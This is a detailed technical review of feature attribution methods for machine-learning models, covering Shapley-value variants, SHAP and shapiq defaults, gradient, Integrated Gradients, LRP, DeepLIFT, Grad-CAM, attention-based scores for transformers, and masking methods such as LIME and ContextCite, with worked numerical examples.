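Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal absence tests a model on inputs it was not trained to handle, and that it can give different scores to two models that behave identically on all real inputs. To illustrate this, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its global marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar, presumably because the retrained network inferred sex from features such as marital status and relationship.

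Sundararajan and Najmi worry about the opposite mistake, in which an auditor sees a conditional score for a sensitive feature and wrongly concludes that the model uses it. The two concerns are compatible, because whether a model uses the sex column is a different question from whether its predictions carry information about sex. A fairness audit may need to answer both.

Frye and colleagues also tested the rules on a task with a known answer. In each normal row of their artificial data, all 20 features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite value from the rest. A tree-based detector found every outlier. To be correct, an explanation had to give its five largest scores to those first five features. Marginal scores failed for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise and for two-thirds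 at the highest noise level. Conditional scores failed far less often. Marginal absence does badly here because combining values from different rows creates new outliers, which the detector then flags. The task suits conditional absence unusually well because outliers in these data are defined as rows that break the usual correlations.

In another experiment, they trained random forests to predict whether people had taken LSD, using ten features that described their use of other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature matched its global conditional score in a single forest trained on all ten. So for an accurate model, conditional scores show how informative each feature is about the outcome.

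### Objections to both, and a division of labour

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) rejects both rules as general measures of importance. It repeats the objection that marginal absence depends on meaningless inputs. If a dataset includes x₃ = x₁ × x₂ as a feature, nearly every value drawn for x₃ will be inconsistent with x₁ and x₂. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the scores make the models look fair.

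Their main objection to conditional absence is that someone must decide which features count as players. In the earlier two-feature game, v is 10 with no features, 30 with A, 20 with B and 70 with both, so A scores 35 and B scores 25. If we add C, an exact copy of B, then under conditional absence B and C score 10 each and A rises to 40. The predictions are unchanged, but B and C together score 20, whereas B alone scored 25. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for a sensitive feature because only one of them included its copy.

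The same problem explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's criticisms, that conditional scores for the sum of two models are not the sum of the scores for each. In their example, each model has one feature and one player, while the combined model has two players. If both features are players in all three models, the scores add up.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right rule depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what drives the bank's model, so the scores should be true to the model, which requires marginal absence. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the disease rather than a particular model, so the scores should be true to the data, which favours conditional absence.

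They tested both cases. For loans, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ordered the features by marginal score. As in Janzing and colleagues' experiments, this result was almost guaranteed, because the model was a logistic regression, and resetting a feature changes the predicted log odds by exactly its marginal score.

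In the more informative gene test, Chen and colleagues took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal score, because some of the genes that the Lasso dropped still got credit. Marginal scores did about as well when the model was an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours. For finding informative features, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the rule for absence.

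### Adding causal knowledge

Conditional absence treats all correlations alike, even though a change in season changes the temperature and heating a garden does not change the season. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]. The "do" means setting the present features to these values in the world, which changes any features they cause but not their own causes. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for setting the model's inputs, which is why "interventional" scores in most papers are marginal rather than causal.

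*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) introduced another way to use causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley scores still draw absent features from their distribution given the present ones, but average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. This gives up the symmetry axiom and moves credit towards root causes. An analyst can also reverse the order to favour immediate causes.

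For the copied feature, the scores depend on why the two features are always equal:

| Causal assumption | Causal scores (x₁, x₂) | Asymmetric scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 |
| A hidden factor causes both | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The data are the same in all three rows, so the causal assumption has to come from outside the data. Neither asymmetric nor causal scores need a complete causal diagram. Asymmetric scores can use any partial order, even a single feature known to come first. Causal scores also require a partial order, and a judgement about whether the correlated features in each group that the order leaves together influence one another or share a hidden cause. Both methods need estimates of how the features depend on one another, which makes them slower than marginal scores.

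Heskes and colleagues applied the methods to bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on one day in October 2012 and another in December, and the model predicted just over 6,100 rentals for the first and 6,200 for the second. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days, with most of the credit going to temperature. With causal scores, some credit also went to the season, which distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one. With asymmetric scores, most of the credit went to the season.

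In the census data, Frye, Rowat and Feige placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, because it predicts later features such as occupation and working hours. Someone studying discrimination might want that result, but it depends heavily on the assumed order. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. Neither feature affects the other, but if an analyst declares that one comes first, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2, while the causal scores do not change.

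### What the software does

Many users make this choice without noticing, by passing data to a function or leaving it out. In SHAP, the tree explainer takes an optional background dataset and draws values for absent features from its rows. By default, the explainer computes marginal scores if the user supplies this dataset and uses a method called "tree path dependent" otherwise. This automatic choice has been the official default since version 0.47, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes the same behaviour when a user supplies data. The shapiq package defaults to the path-dependent method, so two analysts who accept the defaults can get different scores for the same model.

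The path-dependent method starts at the top of a tree. If a split uses a present feature, the method follows the patient's branch. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. Kumar and colleagues class this as conditional absence, but it is a mixture. The earlier tree, which splits on age and then on emergency admission for patients over 70, predicts 9 days for emergency patients over 70, 6 days for other patients over 70, and 5 days for younger patients. Suppose half of all patients are over 70, and that emergencies make up 80% of this group and 20% of younger patients. The average prediction is then 6.7 days, so the scores for an 80-year-old emergency patient must account for the remaining 2.3 days.

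| Rule | Age | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +1.40 | +0.90 |
| Conditional | +1.25 | +1.05 |
| Path-dependent | +1.85 | +0.45 |

When only age is present, the path-dependent method weights the emergency branches using only admissions of patients over 70, as conditional absence would. When only the emergency feature is present, it weights the age branches using all patients, as marginal absence would. Age therefore scores higher than under either rule, only because the tree splits on it first. Frye and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their drug data, where TreeSHAP's scores were close to the marginal ones but larger for the most predictive feature. The method gives a score of zero to features the trees never use, so it cannot reveal proxies as conditional absence can.

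For other models, SHAP's standard option for tabular data, Independent, uses marginal absence and cuts the background data to 100 rows unless the user raises the limit. The tree explainer's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. If predictions have a standard deviation of 2 days, the reference prediction has a standard error of 0.2 days with 100 random rows and about 0.06 days with 1,000. An analyst can check whether this error matters by recomputing the scores with a new background sample. SHAP also has an Impute option, which fills in absent features from the present ones, and a Partition option, which groups correlated features.

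### Changing the comparison group changes the question

The size of the background dataset affects how precise the scores are, and which cases it contains affects what they mean. As Kumar and colleagues point out, scores explain why the model made one prediction rather than another, and the background dataset determines that other prediction. The overall average is not always a sensible comparison. In the copied-feature example, the reference prediction is 1/2, which the model never outputs.

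Compared with the average patient, the 80-year-old emergency patient in the linear hospital model scored +1.0 for age, +0.9 for the emergency and −0.4 for diagnoses. Other 80-year-old emergency patients have four other illnesses on average, and their average predicted stay is 8.1 days, 0.8 days longer than this patient's. Compared only with them, the patient scores zero for age and emergency and −0.8 for diagnoses. Both sets of scores are correct. A hospital manager planning beds might want the comparison with all patients, while a doctor on a ward for elderly emergency patients would probably learn more from the narrower one.

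A comparison group can also exclude explanations the reader cannot use. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a reference that matches the applicant on features they cannot change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the whole difference is attributed to features the applicant can change. The background can also be limited to approved applicants. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues later tested eight variants with analysts, including selecting rows by the model's output in this way.

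### Matching the rule to the question

The choice of rule should follow from the question, and the analyst should settle the question before computing any scores.

| Question | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this case differ from one particular other case? | Fixed reference | A reference case that means something to the reader |
| Which inputs does the model use to tell this case from a group? | Marginal absence | Background rows from that group |
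| What does each feature's value reveal about the prediction, including through other features? | Conditional absence | A good estimate of how the features depend on each other, and a fixed list of players |
| How would the prediction change if the feature changed in the world? | Causal absence | A partial causal order and a judgement about the remaining correlations |

Marginal absence is the best starting point for checking what drives a model, because it gives no credit to inputs the model ignores. If the features are strongly correlated, the analyst should also show some of the filled-in rows to someone who knows the field and ask whether such cases could exist. If many could not, switching correlated features on and off together is safer, as is choosing a comparison group closer to the case. Conditional scores are worth adding when the model may be using a proxy for a sensitive feature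 such as sex, although comparing its predictions for men and women directly is often simpler.

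## Scores from gradients and backward propagation

Shapley methods run a model many times on altered inputs. Neural networks allow an approach that takes less computation, because the software that trains them can already calculate how the output responds to every number in the network. Gradient and propagation methods build scores from these responses, often with a single extra pass. They don't work on decision trees, whose output changes in steps and so has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

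### The plain gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the change in the output per unit of change in feature i, for a very small change with the other features fixed. Take an invented network with inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 and two hidden units, A and B:

- A = max(0, 3x₁ + x₂) = 5
- B = max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) = 2
- output = 2A + 3B = 16

The function max(0, z), or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer. The output rises by 2 per unit of A and by 3 per unit of B. A and B are both above zero, so small changes pass through the ReLUs unchanged. The slope for x₁ is therefore 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18, and the slope for x₂ is 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −1. One backward pass gives every slope. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so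 nudging them one at a time would take over 150,000 runs.

Each pixel has a slope for red, green and blue. A common way to draw the result is to show the largest of the three absolute values, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Dropping the sign is often sensible for photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, which may be darker or lighter than its background, so the sign of the slope depends on the scene. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white on black.

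These pictures tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the image that look irrelevant. The speckle may accurately reflect how the network works, but Smilkov and colleagues found another likely cause, which is that slopes can change sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually added noise to a photograph, but so little that a person could not tell the final version from the original. The network classified every version correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel varied widely. A slope at one exact point may therefore give little information about the image as a person sees it.

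The gradient is also near zero wherever the output is flat. If a network already gives "dog" a probability close to 1 for a photograph, making the ears slightly clearer barely raises that probability, so the ears get a gradient near zero even if they helped produce the high probability.

### Multiplying by the input and averaging over noise

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which turns a rate of change into a contribution. In the invented network it gives 18 × 1 = 18 for x₁ and −1 × 2 = −2 for x₂. For images, the resulting maps look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since multiplying by an image adds its edges to the map. The method also shares the plain gradient's problem with flat outputs, because a slope of zero gives a score of zero whatever the feature's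 value.

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients from many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey show that the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, which averages its output over nearby inputs. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Many programs average absolute values instead, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

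The original SmoothGrad paper offers visual evidence for the method. It reports an inspection of 200 images in which SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those of two other methods. This shows that the maps are easier to read, but not that they are more accurate. Guided backpropagation shows why judging maps by eye is risky. It discards negative slopes at every ReLU and produces very crisp pictures, but replacing the network's weights with random numbers barely changes them.

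### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients solves the problem of flat outputs by collecting slopes all the way from the reference x′ to the input x. The points on the straight line between them are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. Let g(α) be the model's output at each point. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at that point.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′(α) from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Since g′ is a sum with one term per feature, its integral is too, and each feature's term is its score:

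IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Completeness therefore holds by construction. The kinks in a ReLU network do no harm, because the line normally crosses them only at isolated points.

The earlier example of a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat is f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its slope at x = 2 is 0. SmoothGrad barely helps because, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, only about 2% of the samples fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.02. Integrated Gradients, with a reference of 0, averages the slope along the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

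Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, two of the five slopes are 1, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96. By completeness, the scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so a gap means that m is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5%, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Errors in different features can cancel, so individual scores may be wrong even when the total matches. It is safer to also double m and see whether the individual scores change.

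The total is the same along any path, so completeness is not a reason to choose the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repairs the argument with four longer lists of conditions, each satisfied only by Integrated Gradients within some class of methods. One condition is that changing a feature's units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, should not change the scores.

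### Choosing a reference and a path

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) means that a feature equal to its reference value always scores zero. For images, the usual reference is entirely black, so black pixels get no credit. If a network recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball scores zero and all the credit goes to the background. With a white reference, all the credit would go to the ball.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose prediction is close to zero and which contains no sign of any object. The first condition is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the reference, the attributions would reflect the tampering. Text networks represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and for these the reference is a list of zeros. No word has this embedding,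 but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works, perhaps because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) leaves Integrated Gradients out of its comparison, partly because the choice of reference can greatly affect the scores and users normally have no known answer to tune it against.

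Expected gradients avoids relying on one reference by averaging over many:

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ), over random data rows x′ and random α

Each draw uses one row and one point on the line, so 200 draws take about as much computation as Integrated Gradients with 200 points. The black ball now gets credit whenever the drawn photograph is brighter where the ball is. With enough draws, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the references. For the flat function at x = 2, a reference of 0 gives a score of 1 and a reference of 1.5 gives a score of 0, so the expected gradient is ½ if the two references are equally common.

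The SHAP software offers a version called GradientSHAP, which can also add noise to the input. Despite its name, it does not generally converge to Shapley scores. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, note that it assumes that features are independent and that the model is nearly linear between the reference and the input. With a single reference and no added noise, it divides the credit in the earlier min(x₁, x₂) example the same way Integrated Gradients does.

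The straight line also passes through unrealistic inputs. A path from a black image to a photograph includes very dim photographs, and a path from a planned to an emergency admission includes an admission coded as 40% emergency. As with marginal absence, the model's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary. Sarpong and Commey describe two alternatives for images. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model's slopes to choose the path, which keeps completeness but no longer guarantees that interchangeable features get equal scores.

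### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, in 2015. It treats the output as a fixed quantity, called relevance, and passes it back through the network so that every layer holds the same total. A unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to its value. If zᵢⱼ is input i's value times its weight into unit j, the basic rule is

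Rᵢ = Σ over j of ( zᵢⱼ / Σ over k of zₖⱼ ) × Rⱼ

In the invented network, the output is 16: A contributes 2 × 5 = 10 and B contributes 3 × 2 = 6. A's value of 5 is 3 from x₁ plus 2 from x₂, and B's value of 2 is 4 from x₁ minus 2 from x₂.

| | Through A | Through B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 × 3/5 = 6 | 6 × 4/2 = 12 | 18 |
| x₂ | 10 × 2/5 = 4 | 6 × (−2)/2 = −6 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 16 |

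The rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 4 and −3.9, its value is 0.1, and the inputs get 40 and −39 times its relevance. The ε-rule limits this by adding a small number to the denominator, but loses some relevance. Biases, the constants in a network's formulas, also absorb some of the relevance. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to test the software, since the scores should then add up to the output.

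In deep image networks the ε-rule still gives noisy maps, so practitioners often use the γ-rule, which gives cleaner maps by adding weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1 it doubles them, so the contributions to B become 8 from x₁ and −2 from x₂, and B passes back 8 and −2 instead of 12 and −6. A's division does not change. The scores become 14 and 2, which still add up to 16, but the score for x₂ has changed from −2 to +2 even though raising x₂ lowers the output. Because the γ-rule can reverse the sign of a score, a reader who wants to know which features count against a prediction needs to know which rule the software used.

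### DeepLIFT and the known equivalences

DeepLIFT also works backward through the layers, but it divides up the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a reference. It runs the network on both and replaces each unit's slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the flat function, the ReLU's input, 1 − x, goes from 1 at the reference to −1 at x = 2, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio is (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = ½, whereas the ordinary slope at x = 2 is 0. Passing this ratio back and multiplying by the change in x, which is 2, gives x a score of 1.

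That calculation uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately so that they don't hide each other. With either rule, DeepLIFT needs one backward pass per reference, compared with dozens or hundreds for Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Score of x in the flat function | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
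| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | about 0.02 | about 50 |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, reference 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference 0 | 1 | 20–300 |

LRP gives x a score of 0 because it assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 in the formula. More generally, in a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, apart from the effect of the small stabilising number. Some versions of LRP divide the constants' relevance among the inputs, which would raise the score of x to 1 here.

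More of the methods agree if a ReLU network has no constants. Doubling every input then doubles the output, and the slopes stay the same along the line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a reference of zero therefore also match gradient times input, and in the invented network all four methods give 18 and −2. For networks with constants, Sarpong and Commey report a weaker result from Ancona and colleagues. If the network is a plain sequence of layers, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule approaches Integrated Gradients as the input gets closer to the reference. This result does not hold for networks with attention, which include all current large language models.

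### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image networks by region instead of by pixel. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM works in four steps:

1. Compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the slopes within each map to get one weight per map.
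3. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

Suppose one map has a 4 in its top-left cell and a 0 in its bottom-right cell, and another has a 1 and a 3 in those cells. If their weights are 0.5 and −1, the top-left cell gets 4 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The bottom-right cell gets 0 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −3. Negative totals are set to 0, so the heatmap does not show evidence against the class. The scores also do not add up to the prediction.

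The maps are coarse. In a standard ResNet, a common image network, the last grid is 7 by 7 for a 224-by-224 image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid gives smooth blobs that look more precise than they are. In one chest X-ray dataset that Cedro and Chlebus used, the marked areas of disease averaged 709 pixels, smaller than a single cell, which has 1,024. For vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, they arranged the patch values from the last block in a grid.

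Cedro and Chlebus compared 11 networks using five attribution methods, including Grad-CAM. In most of their comparisons, the maps from larger networks matched the marked regions no better than those from smaller ones.

### Why attention weights are a poor score

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into words or parts of words called tokens. For each token, an attention layer combines information from the others. It gives every other token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of lists of numbers called values. The weights are easy to read and look like importance scores, so many early explanations of transformers just displayed them.

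An attention weight measures how much a token's value counts, but not what the value contains. If two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0 and 10, the result is 1, and all of it comes from the token with the smaller weight. The weights also do not capture information that travels through other parts of the network, including the feed-forward layers, where researchers have located much of a language model's factual knowledge. The same weights apply to every possible output, so they cannot show why the model produced one word rather than another. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights do not always match gradient-based scores or the model's behaviour, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting LRP*.

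Attention rollout is an attempt to get better scores from attention weights by multiplying them together across layers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tested it along with many other methods in *AttnLRP*. They replaced inputs in order from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output. A larger gap is better, and random scores give a gap near zero.

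| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP, attention held fixed | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

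On the language model, plain rollout did worse than random scores. Weighting the attention by gradients brought rollout close to the best method on next-word prediction. So attention weights contain useful information, but only when combined with a measure of how they affect the output.

### Propagation rules for transformers

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early use of LRP on transformers, to measure the relevance of their attention heads. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as two components that make gradient-based scores unreliable in these networks. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the numbers leaves the result almost unchanged. Gradient times input measures the effect of scaling the input, so it loses nearly all the relevance at this step.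 To fix both components, the 2022 paper treated the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, which makes the components linear.

When the weights are held constant, relevance flows back only through the values. In the example with two tokens, the value of the second token gets all of it. Achtibat and colleagues object that this ignores how the network computed its weights. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half the relevance to the value and half to the weight. It passes the weight's half back through softmax, the function that makes the weights add up to 1, and then divides it equally between the query and the key, the two lists of numbers that determined the weight.

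In the table, this seems to help most on language models. For photographs, the simpler version scored 6.06 and AttnLRP 6.19, both with the γ-rule. The simpler version scored only 2.53 with the ε-rule, so the treatment of ordinary layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention.

These methods are now simple to run. Arras and colleagues proved that LRP and AttnLRP are both gradient times input on a slightly modified network that treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass. The modification does not change the predictions. On two models, their version of AttnLRP ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *RelP* (2025) applies similar rules to the internal components of language models to find which ones carry out a task.

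The same study by Arras and colleagues tested the methods on 29,000 real sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. When the model chooses correctly, a good explanation should give the verb's subject a high score. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit is another method that holds the attention weights fixed and traces contributions back through the layers.

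| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| LRP, attention held fixed | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | not run | 87% | 69% |
| Size of the gradient | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

No method was best on all three models, and the authors could not explain why. The plain gradient tied for first place on BERT but was barely better than chance on Llama, so a method's good result on one model is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

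*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's rule of splitting a product's score equally between two factors can give scores that depend on the order of the calculation. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the 2 gets 12 instead. Splitting the product among all three factors in one step would give each 8, which is also its Shapley score with a reference of zero.

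They also compared both versions of LRP with the effect of removing one token at a time from film reviews, using BERT. The version that holds attention fixed matched this effect more closely, especially in the middle and later layers. This seems to contradict Achtibat and colleagues, but the two groups used different models and measures. Removing single tokens is also an imperfect standard, because it misses words that can replace each other, as in the "1 OR 1" example.

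Bakish and colleagues found another gap in earlier versions of LRP, which gave no credit to the numbers that encode each token's position. A transformer learns the order of the words from these numbers. If a model adds them to the word's embedding, the relevance that belongs to the position is lost from the total. Their method treats each input as a word together with its position and gives each part a share of the relevance. It outperformed AttnLRP on text and images. However, it adds up only the positive parts to get one score per token, so it can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

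Later work has made the rules easier to apply to new networks but has not settled which rules to use. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition instead of whole layers, so no one has to write new rules for each design. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a method from the same year that again holds the attention weights fixed.

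To explain three transformers that analyse gene activity in cells, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested several combinations of LRP rules on each model and kept the one with the best faithfulness. LRP beat the other methods on all three models, but the best combination included AttnLRP's rule for only two of them. The third did better without that rule, even though it was a language model adapted to cell data, like one of the other two. Anyone applying LRP to a new transformer should probably run the same comparison before relying on the scores.

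## Scores from masking parts of the input

Masking methods change the input, run the model again and compare the results. They need only the model's outputs, unlike propagation methods, which need rules that suit each network's design. The same masking procedure therefore works for a decision tree, an image network or a language model.

### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion covers one part of the input, reruns the model and records how far the output falls. For a photograph, the cover may be a grey square that moves across the image. The size of the square matters because a square smaller than the object leaves part of the object visible. For text, researchers usually remove one word or sentence at a time and call the procedure leave-one-out.

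It works poorly when the input contains the same evidence twice. Suppose someone asks a language model when a ferry leaves, and two sentences in the prompt give the time as 9 am. The model answers "9 am" with a probability of 90% if the prompt contains at least one of them and 10% if it contains neither. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, so both score 0, although together they raise it by 80 percentage points. As in the "1 OR 1" example, this can be solved by removing both at once in some of the runs.

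### LIME, step by step

LIME removes several parts at once and summarises the results with a linear model:

1. Divide the input into features, such as words or image patches, and make many copies of it, each with a random selection of features removed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, usually exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width.
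4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which features are present, with a penalty or limit that sets most coefficients to zero.
5. Use the coefficients as the scores.

The ferry example has only four possible copies, so LIME can run the model on all of them. If D is the number of removed sentences and the fit has no penalty, the kernel width changes each sentence's score as follows.

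| Kernel width | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | All copies weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of each sentence (points) | 0.0 | 4.9 | 29 | 38 | 40 |

A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the copy that lacks both sentences, so LIME's scores are nearly the same as occlusion's. A wide kernel gives that copy about as much weight as the others, and each sentence gets close to half of the 80 points, which is its Shapley score. The model's outputs are the same in every column, so LIME scores mean little unless the analyst also reports the kernel width. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) class LIME with the gradient as a local approximation, and warn that such scores may not hold for changes outside the neighbourhood used to compute them.

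With more features, LIME can try only a sample of the possible copies, which adds another source of error. Suppose five sentences give the ferry's time and each copy keeps each sentence with probability ½. On average, one copy in 32 lacks all five, so a run with 32 copies has a 36% chance of including no such copy. The output then never changes and all five sentences score 0, while another run may give them all positive scores. As with KernelSHAP, repeated runs with new random seeds show how much the sampling affects the scores.

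KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model, but it weights the copies by the Shapley formula instead of by distance, and it forces the scores to add up to the full change in the output. The scores begin to differ when three sentences give the ferry's time. A fit that weights all eight copies equally gives each sentence 20 points, or 60 in total. KernelSHAP gives each sentence 26.7 points, which add up to the full change of 80.

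RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced for images in 2018, hides random regions of an image thousands of times. Instead of fitting a regression, it scores each pixel by the model's average output over the copies where that pixel is visible. In the example with two ferry sentences, each of them scores 90% and an unrelated sentence scores 70%. So the scores can rank features, but an irrelevant feature does not score zero.

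### Masking a language model's prompt

For a language model, the analyst has to decide what counts as a feature, which output to score and what to put in place of removed text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) lets a feature be anything from a word to a whole document, and mostly uses sentences. It scores the probability of the model's original answer to the full prompt. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. To explain one statement in a longer answer, it scores only that statement's tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place. Because the answer is fixed, each masked prompt needs only one pass through the model, which doesn't have to generate new text.

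Because the answer is fixed, the score also depends on its exact wording. If removing a sentence makes the model write "nine in the morning" instead of "9 am", the probability of the original answer falls even though the meaning is the same.

ContextCite masks sentences by deleting them and otherwise follows LIME closely. Each masked prompt keeps a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average. The method converts the answer's probability to log odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and fits a sparse linear model to them, weighting all the masked prompts equally. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so a sparse model needs fewer masked prompts. In one example, ContextCite used 32 masked prompts to trace an answer about the weather in Antarctica mainly to two of the context's 98 sentences.

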